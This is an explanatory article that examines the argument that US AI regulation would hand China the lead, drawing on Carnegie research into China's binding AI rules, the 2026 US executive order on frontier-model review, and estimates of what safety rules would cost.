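# Carnegie's China research and the argument that US AI regulation would cede ground to China

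## The argument that regulating AI would hand China the lead

China has issued binding AI rules since 2021, which Matt Sheehan and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, have documented in detail. Yet American opponents of new AI rules often say that regulation at home would let China pull ahead, because the Chinese government will not bind its own companies. Politicians, investors and companies have used this "China won't regulate" argument against federal orders and state bills, and in favor of laws that would stop the states from legislating on AI.

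The argument helped stop Donald Trump from signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and added that nothing should get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026).

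The draft responded to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had developed but kept from general release because it was good at finding security holes in software. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 90 days of early access to their most powerful models. Pigman reported in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) that companies had pushed for 14 days. That morning David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, reportedly called the president to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory.

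Accounts of the cancellation differ. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* cites people familiar with the matter who said Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade the White House. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both say the conversations with Trump took place only afterwards. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump gave China as the reason, but it may not have been the only one.

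Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Under the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give officials up to 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the National Security Agency decides which ones the order covers based on their hacking ability. The trusted partners are outside organizations that get early access to strengthen their defenses. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) and much of the press describe the scheme more loosely, as testing before public release.

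Like the May draft, the order rules out mandatory licensing. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the versions: the shorter window and a consulting role for the Secretary of Commerce. An objection about losing to China had led to a twelve-day delay and shortened a voluntary preview by sixty days.

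### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China does not regulate its AI companies, or will not.
2. Regulation slows a country's AI.
3. The ground lost to China would matter more than the harms that the regulation prevents.

Therefore the United States should not regulate AI.

Advocates seldom state the whole argument at once, and they often mention China only in passing. Sacks, for instance, said in January 2025 that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

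That aside matters because a race is relative. If rules slowed both countries equally, the gap between them would stay the same. But the existence of Chinese regulations doesn't by itself refute the argument. An opponent of US rules can accept that China regulates and argue that its rules are less burdensome, or that officials waive them when they cause problems. Someone who thinks a given American rule would impose almost no burden can also reject the conclusion without knowing anything about China. The argument also depends on what "regulation" means. In these disputes the word has covered everything from a voluntary 30-day preview to a federal license, and the premise that regulation causes delay may hold for the license but not the preview.

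Two other claims accompany this one. The first is that China will not slow its development of frontier AI. This claim belongs to the 2026 debate on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown at the frontier. Pacing is different from regulation, since a government can impose heavy duties on chatbots while urging its laboratories to go as fast as they can, but the two are easily confused. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether AI companies should slow down or be regulated. Trump answered both questions by saying that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins," according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee quoted in the same report, hoped instead that the two countries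 would slow down together. Trump has since rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The other claim is that China will "write the rules" for the world. Unlike the "China won't regulate" argument, it is usually used to argue for regulation: on this view, China is an eager regulator whose standards will spread unless America produces its own. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, used it in 2023 as a reason for Congress to regulate. Opponents of regulation can use it too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, when Senator Bernie Sanders called in 2026 for international cooperation on AI rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

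### Who has made the argument

The argument predates ChatGPT. American officials and defense contractors began talking about an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in the field by 2030. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who operated under different rules.

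Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an example of how far the mood shifted after that. Before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, he asked for more regulation than most senators had in mind: a new agency to license the most capable systems, tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. At that point, competition with China was an argument for wider rules. When Senator Lindsey Graham said that Congress would never get this right without dealing with China, Altman replied that there had to be "some sort of set of controls that do have global effect," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

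Two years later, on May 8, 2025, Altman testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race". The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened with China's 2030 goal and told colleagues that the country faced "a fork in the road", according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. When Cruz asked how far ahead America was, Altman answered "not a huge amount of time," according to Fortune (2025). Altman still wanted "sensible regulation", provided that it "does not slow us down". He said of proposals to have a federal institute set AI standards, "I don't think we need it," but allowed that it could help, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session. According to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before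 release, which is nearly the opposite of what he requested in 2023.

The fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, took place between the two hearings. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). Opponents invoked China throughout. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, made a similar argument in *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success* (Kelly, 2024).

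The investor Vinod Khosla gave the fullest version of the argument, with all three premises, in an opinion piece that appears in GovTech as *Calif. AI Bill Misunderstands Path of Progress*. Khosla wrote that China was developing AI without the constraints the bill would impose, and that "no amount of legislation will compel China to play by the same rules." He argued that regulation would drive projects out of California, as it had already driven his own green cement ventures to Utah, and that more advanced AI in Chinese hands was a far larger danger than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". But Khosla did not oppose regulation itself. In the same article, he praised Biden's executive order, which Sacks later said had hamstrung American companies, and he wanted the federal government to take charge of AI safety.

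Since 2025 the main dispute has been over preemption, the use of federal power to override state laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has been among its most persistent advocates. Thierer (2025) told a House Science subcommittee on April 8 that Congress must not let "fear-based policies" impede American AI, "or else China wins". Weeks later he asked an Energy and Commerce subcommittee for a moratorium on state AI rules and quoted the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, on the need to avoid regulating "like Europe or California regulates". The House passed a ten-year moratorium that May, but it never became law.

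Trump then signed an order against burdensome state AI laws in December 2025 and proposed a national legislative framework the following March. The White House lists both in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Pillsbury (2026), by June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill to suspend some state laws was circulating in Congress, and the Justice Department had joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

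### The best case for it, and the complaint about interests

A good advocate would start with how narrow the American lead is. Thierer told Congress in 2024 that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a Chinese surprise. Ten months later he returned and said he was stunned. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model, R1, that competed with the best American models at lower cost, and Alibaba and Tencent had followed within weeks. A delay of a few months could use up much of a lead that short.

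The lead matters because AI has military as well as commercial uses. Thierer adds that it also matters for values, because DeepSeek's model censors its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, and a world that runs on cheap Chinese models would import some of that censorship. In making this point, Thierer concedes that Beijing controls its AI companies closely. Thierer's case therefore depends on American rules being burdensome and Chinese dominance being worse, and much less than Khosla's on the idea that China leaves its developers alone.

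Thierer's remaining worry is that international safety treaties would restrain Western countries while China raced ahead, much as the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and went on making them in secret. In the United States, state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI-related bills in under five months of 2025, and a founder working in a garage cannot comply with hundreds of different definitions.

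Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the May draft, concede part of this argument. They call a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", since a laboratory that takes part releases its models later than one that does not. They doubt that the government has enough staff to test every model in the queue, noting that developers released six in three months. They also accept that a voluntary program can become a template for a compulsory one.

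These points make it plausible that some rules would slow American companies, but they don't show by how much. Thierer's testimony compares the lightly regulated American internet of the 1990s with Europe's weaker technology sector. The two regions differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, oversight really holds back innovation, and the country ends up safer overall. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which Abiri says shows that a lead gained by giving up safety would soon disappear. Thierer treats much the same convergence as a reason to move faster. Which of them is right depends on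 whether the rules in question would delay American companies by days or by years, and neither has measured that.

Abiri also thinks the argument survives because it suits the powerful, and the Transformer article develops this charge at length. In its proposals to the government for the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation long concerned with catastrophic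 risks.

The evidence of self-interest is strong, but it does not show that the argument is false. The industry is also divided. Anthropic has cited the race with China in asking for tighter government limits on chip exports, which the chipmaker Nvidia calls misguided. Anthropic and OpenAI had also indicated that they favored the voluntary vetting that Trump shelved in May, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

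### The Carnegie researchers

Whether China regulates its AI companies is a question of fact, and Carnegie's research addresses it. Sheehan is a senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia Program and co-director of its China AI Initiative, which works from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Scott Singer, a frequent co-author, publishes under Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program. Carnegie takes no positions on public policy, so its researchers' conclusions are their own. Sheehan takes a side in the American dispute. The day after Trump signed the June order, he published a reply to the claim that such measures help China.

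Sheehan has also complained that people outside China either dismiss its AI rules as irrelevant or use them as a political prop. Dismissing the rules lets the claim that China will not regulate AI go unchecked. Using them as a prop more often helps politicians who want American rules, who can cite China's without asking what is in them.

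## What China requires of AI companies

China does regulate its AI companies. Since 2021 it has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, the labeling of AI-generated content and AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of most of them. It is harder to say how much the rules demand in practice, whom they don't cover and how strictly officials apply them.

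### How Sheehan traces a rule

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls his method reverse engineering. He splits a finished regulation into its concepts and requirements and traces each one back to the people who thought of it. He describes a policy funnel with four layers. The first is real-world events that seem to need a response. In the second, Xi Jinping's worldview and Communist Party ideology determine whether an event counts as a problem, and of what kind. In the third, scholars, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about solutions, and in the fourth, the bureaucracies write the text. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found little sign that Xi had dictated the details of AI rules.

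The rules on recommendation algorithms, for instance, include a provision protecting workers whose schedules and pay are set by software. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces it to an exposé of food delivery that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. The algorithms of the two dominant companies, Meituan and Ele.me, allowed so little time per order that riders ran red lights, and some died. The magazine drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. The article went viral, state media joined the criticism, and within a year the CAC had added worker protections to its draft rules. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the article prompted the provision. An engineering manager at one of the platforms later told him that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, though riders' conditions seem to have stayed grueling.

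The method is better at explaining the rules that officials adopted than the proposals they dropped, and much of the drafting happens in private. Sheehan also leaves out laws that affect AI without targeting it, such as the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, so his papers understate the total legal burden on a Chinese developer.

### The binding rules

**Recommendation algorithms (2021).** Four agencies signed these rules on the last day of 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They apply to companies that use algorithms to decide what people in China see online. This includes news feeds, short videos, search rankings and shopping sites, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Companies must let users switch off recommendations and delete the tags used to profile them. They may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and they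 must be able to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to suit official priorities.

These rules also created the algorithm registry, a CAC database that later regulations reuse. Within ten working days of starting a service, a company must file any algorithm in it that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The public sees only a short description of each algorithm, but Sheehan learned from the filing website's user manual that the company must also list its training datasets for the CAC, declare whether the input data include biometric or identity information, and upload an assessment of its own security. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. The officials receiving the filings were new to the subject, and at one meeting representatives of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, resorted to metaphors to explain how their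 algorithms worked.

**Deep synthesis (2022).** "Deep synthesis" means using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. Officials used to speak of deepfakes, but in a 2020 report the technology company Tencent argued that the word stigmatized a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Officials adopted the new term, but it covered far more than face-swapping, so Sheehan thinks Tencent may have helped bring about a broader regulation than it wanted. Companies that offer deep synthesis services must review prompts and outputs, register users under their real names, and put a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. Companies that supply the underlying technology must carry out security assessments and file with the registry too.

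**Generative AI (2023).** The CAC finalized the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules already covered chatbots on paper, but the CAC decided they were not enough. The generative AI measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. The measures added duties on training data and what a model may produce. Sheehan considers them by far the most consequential of China's AI rules because in practice they require extensive testing before release.

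**Labeling (2025).** A separate regulation, in effect since September 1, 2025, sets out how services must label AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan (2026) note in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the national standard with the technical details was ready when the CAC released the regulation, and that both took effect the same day. By contrast, after the 2023 measures, companies waited months to learn how officials wanted them to test their models.

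**AI companions (2026).** The newest rules took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Every two hours, they must remind users who seem dependent on the service how long they have been using it. They must also contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life appears to be in danger. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment has been submitted before they list the product.

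The final rules omit some of the most burdensome requirements in the CAC's December 2025 draft. The draft would have required companies to get each user's consent before training on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan called this a major blow to developers and expected the CAC to soften it. The final rules require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. The draft would also have required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm, whereas the final rules give companies more choice in how to intervene.

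### One chatbot's route to release

China's generative AI measures give little detail on how a company should test a chatbot before offering it to the public. For that, a company would have turned to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, from TC260, the standards committee that works with the CAC. Since November 2025, companies have also had a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the national standard. The word translated as "safety" in both documents, *anquan* (安全), can also mean "security".

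Before training a model, a company must sample each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it must check again and then filter all of it.

Next it writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and copyright infringement. It also needs two smaller banks, one of questions that the chatbot should refuse and one of questions that it should answer. The 2025 standard sets these thresholds:

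| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

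To pass a test of 1,000 questions, the chatbot can give no more than 100 unacceptable answers. The score is based on the model's raw output, so the company can't add a filter to help a bad model pass. A model that refused everything would produce very little unacceptable content, but it would fail the last test, which allows it to refuse at most 15 of the 300 ordinary questions.

The 90 percent pass mark applies to all the risks combined, so a chatbot can do badly on some of them and still pass. Seventeen of the 31 risks need at least 50 questions each and the other 14 need at least 20, for a total of 1,130. The company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. In a bank of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions would supply about 25 of the 1,000 drawn at random. A chatbot that got all 25 wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points, and it could fail three such risks completely and still pass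 if it did well on the rest.

The company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to do it. If it runs them itself, the 2024 document requires its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance to sign the report. The company must then file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office, a process the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

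Chinese registries are usually a formality, but in 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance of a company's filing until they were satisfied with the model. Sheehan observes that this made the registry work more like a licensing system. Previously, a company could launch a model and file within ten days. Now it must complete the filing before it can legally release the model, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information policy. After release, it must keep monitoring the chatbot and reassess it after major updates.

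By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 in March and April, according to its next notice, bringing the total to 868 by the end of April 2026. This total excludes hundreds of apps that run on a model someone else has filed, which go through a simpler local registration.

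### What the rules leave out

The 2023 measures were much looser than the CAC's first draft. The draft, from April 2023, would have required providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and their chatbots' answers, which no developer of language models knew how to do. Under the 2025 standard, companies are instead to use technical measures to reduce errors. The CAC also removed the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) explains. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials are to seek correction first, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

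The biggest exemption is in Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without filing it under these rules. Since March 2026, separate measures on ethical review have required organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to Latham & Watkins. These measures might cover some internal research, but ethical review is a different kind of check from testing a model before release.

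China also has no comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly the equivalent of the US cabinet, announced that it would prepare a draft for the legislature that year. In January 2026 the lawyers 贾 and 龙 wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China still had no dedicated AI statute, so the companion rules had to draw their authority from general laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. The law was still unfinished in July, when the national planning agency spoke of speeding it up, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Without the law there are gaps between the existing rules, but those rules are still binding.

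### Whether officials enforce them

A defender of the "China won't regulate" argument can reply that Chinese officials look away when growth is at stake, and there is some evidence for this. In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the national standard, Georgetown University's research center CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter clauses when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Singer and Sheehan report that the 2023 measures included a vague call to combat AI addiction that nobody followed up. They also say that the CAC has spent three years streamlining compliance to avoid hurting the industry. By 2025 it was accepting an average of more than one new service a day. The penalties are also small for a company like Tencent. A company that breaks the companion rules and causes harm to someone's life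 or health faces a fine of at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000.

Chinese regulators don't need large fines because they can keep a product off the market. According to Sheehan, some companies at first waited several months for permission to launch, and others switched from generative AI to industrial applications after looking at the requirements. He says the process has since become smoother, partly because officials who once needed metaphors to understand AI have now spent years reviewing test results. Even so, Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that Chinese AI companies faced "perhaps the highest compliance burden" in the world.

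Officials also act against products already on the market. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules. Most of these could be small apps, so the total is weak evidence of how officials treat the leading laboratories.

The evidence fits a regulator that enforces its rules but relaxes them when they get in the way, not one that leaves companies alone. It is less clear how much the rules still burden developers. The CAC's tallies include only services that completed filing. They don't show how long those services waited or how many companies gave up, and Sheehan doesn't estimate either.

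## Whether regulation costs a country its lead, and who cites China's example

Sheehan's June 2026 commentary rests on the idea that if regulation slows a country's AI, the effect should be visible in China. He wrote that Chinese companies had worked for four years under the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world, and had largely caught up with the United States in that time. He concluded that a country can regulate AI and still compete in it.

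When the generative AI measures took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead, Chinese companies began to release models that rivaled American ones in ability and were more efficient. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of US technology stocks.

Sheehan concedes that the rules did not cause China's catch-up, that they delayed the release of Chinese models at first, and that they drove some firms out of generative AI. He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, which gets so much attention because it is the factor governments control. China produces more top-tier AI researchers than any other country, and companies the size of Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. American companies have far more money and computing power,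 which Sheehan thinks helped them regain some of their lead in the year before he wrote.

Sheehan also gives some credit to the way China regulates, which officials there call "small, fast, flexible". Chinese officials wrote narrow rules for particular problems, reused the tools from one regulation in the next, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped to draft. Sheehan wants American officials to get the same practice, and points to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. But he says that plenty of the proposals for American rules would bury companies in paperwork without reducing risks.

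### What the catch-up can show

Sheehan's example refutes the claim that any regulation means losing to China. The premise that regulation slows a country's AI is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without its chatbot rules. Even if the rules delayed Chinese laboratories by, say, three months, the laboratories would still have caught up, and Sheehan could have written the same commentary.

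Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned senators about this kind of reasoning in December 2025. Some critics blame US export controls on chips for speeding up China's own chip industry. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen replied that China had also advanced quickly in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no export controls, and that no one can tell from a few anecdotes what would have happened under another policy.

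Allen's testimony supports Sheehan's ranking of causes. He quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business and the head of DeepSeek, who both named the shortage of advanced chips as their main problem. Neither mentioned regulation in those remarks, though a Chinese executive has good reason not to complain about the CAC in public.

Some Americans explain the catch-up differently. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) attributes it to substantial help from the Communist Party and "highly suspicious means". If Chinese companies caught up largely by copying, their experience is a poor guide for the United States, which as the leader has nobody to copy. A company following others can tolerate some delay, because the research it needs will still be there when it gets permission to launch.

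China's rules do not cover most research, so a laboratory could keep training its next model while the last one waited for approval. China's record therefore offers little evidence about the effects of an American rule that would delay training itself. The first draft of the 2023 measures had covered research and development. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law and policy* (2023) interpreted the narrower final version as a sign that regulators had put innovation and speed ahead of bureaucratic process.

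### Strict when strong, lenient when behind

Another difficulty is that, as Singer and Sheehan find in Carnegie's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), the Chinese government's desire for control depends on how well it thinks the country is doing. Leaders treat technology as a source of growth and loosen controls when they believe China is behind, and tighten controls when they feel strong.

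| Period | How leaders saw China's position | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Invested heavily and regulated little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States in key areas of AI, with strong growth in 2021 | Cracked down on technology companies and wrote the first algorithm and deepfake rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softened the draft generative AI rules and put off a national AI law |
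| Since early 2025 | Strong in AI after DeepSeek, with the economy still weak | Required labels on AI content and watched DeepSeek more closely |

China has both strict rules and strong companies, but it is hard to infer cause and effect from that. The government is more inclined to regulate when companies are strong, so strict rules and strong companies would tend to appear together even if the rules did harm.

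The Chinese government tightened control from 2020 to 2022, then relaxed it after ChatGPT's appearance showed that China had fallen behind. Chinese companies then caught up. An opponent of regulation could cite this as evidence that regulation had held China back, but much of the crackdown had nothing to do with AI rules. It included a $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba and a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi. The algorithm rules from those years barely touched language models, and many of their provisions were too vague to enforce. Singer and Sheehan also describe the standards that followed the softened 2023 measures as "still highly burdensome".

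Chinese officials seem to believe that strict rules can hold back development. When the CAC published its draft rules in April 2023, scholars proposed specific changes, Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones, and the final version adopted many of them. The national planning agency, whose main concern is economic growth, signed it directly after the CAC. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new rules with a phrase common in party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." So China caught up under rules that officials had loosened because it was behind. Its example doesn't test what would happen under an American statute that regulators had no power to relax.

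Since DeepSeek's breakthrough, the Chinese government has been inclined toward control because it is confident in the country's AI, but the weak economy has also pushed it to pursue growth. Carnegie notes reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its employees have had to hand in their passports. Singer and Sheehan did not predict whether the government would put control or growth first.

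### How far behind China is

Advocates of American regulation have sometimes argued that China was behind, not that it had caught up. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", and that the United States could therefore regulate without losing its lead. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and early reviewers found that it struggled with basic math.

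They also expected Chinese rules to make things worse. Developers had only crude ways to control what a language model says, so a company that feared punishment would have to make its chatbot less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would evoke the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The accuracy requirement in the draft rules looked like a serious obstacle.

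Later events made the article outdated. The CAC dropped that requirement the following month, and DeepSeek reached the frontier about a year and a half later. By 2026, *Two Loops*, published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, credited Chinese laboratories with training advances that had become industry standards.

The gap has since reopened somewhat. As evidence, Sheehan cites Mythos, whose hacking abilities he calls extraordinary. But Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, place five Chinese model families "at or near the frontier". They report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Developers may choose those models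 because they are cheap, however, so traffic is a poor measure of ability. As of mid-2026, the United States led in the most capable models, and China was close enough to win customers.

In 2023 the case for American rules was that China was too far behind to overtake a regulated United States. By 2026 China had caught up, and the case became that it had done so while regulated itself. The two arguments are compatible, though it looks suspicious that opposite facts support the same conclusion. If heavy rules slow a country down, they should slow China more than lighter rules slow the United States, and if they don't, the United States has little to fear from regulation. This reasoning holds only as long as American rules are lighter than China's and don't restrict research that China leaves alone.

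### Putting a number on the cost

Sheehan doesn't estimate how much American rules would cost. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, tried to estimate this in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

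Alexander bases his estimate on two nonprofits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He supposes similar work would cost OpenAI $25 million. He guesses that a training run for GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the testing would add 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure to about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

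He then assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If the rules make training 2 percent more expensive, the same budget buys about 2 percent less of it, and the American lead shrinks from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

The tenfold figure may be a little high. Colin Kahl, in his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of the AI Race*, wrote that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around ten percent, according to the text in Foreign Affairs. That is a sevenfold lead. The same division gives these results for larger costs:

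| Added training cost | Tenfold lead becomes | Sevenfold lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 400% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Alexander considers whether his estimate could be ten times too low, which would put the cost of the rules at 10 or 20 percent. Even then, most of the lead would remain. He also thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If equal multiplications of computing power always gain the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost is worth three to six days.

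Almost all the cost figures in this estimate are guesses or hearsay, including the price of GPT-6 and the multiplier from people at AI companies. The conclusion can hold despite large errors in those numbers, but it is much less robust to delay. A law that made every developer wait 30 days before releasing a model would delay each release by that long even if the tests cost very little, and 30 days is roughly five to ten times the delay implied by the 2 percent figure. The company could spend the month training its next model, so the wait would hurt its sales more than its research.

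For comparison, Alexander cites a think tank, the Institute for Progress, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add about ten times as much as China if smuggling continued, but only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its advanced chips. Safety rules would have to make training five times as expensive to cut a tenfold lead to twofold. Alexander finds it telling that David Sacks opposed safety rules and also worked to loosen the export controls.

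Some safety rules might widen the US lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and those protections also defend against Chinese spies. A requirement to track chips would make them harder to smuggle.

Alexander makes an exception for rules that burden the users of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as he describes it, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to check every year for algorithmic discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A small business might give up on AI rather than comply. That worries him because he expects China to compete by deploying slightly worse models faster, in factories and drones for example. Extra computing power doesn't necessarily make up for slow adoption. He doesn't quantify this effect.

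Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thinks regulation would have the opposite effect on users. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) cites a finding that 83 percent of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 percent in the United States. In research by the accounting firm KPMG, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust AI if there were safeguards such as adequate regulation. Poll answers are weak evidence of what people would do, and a law that reassures patients could still discourage the hospital that has to comply with it.

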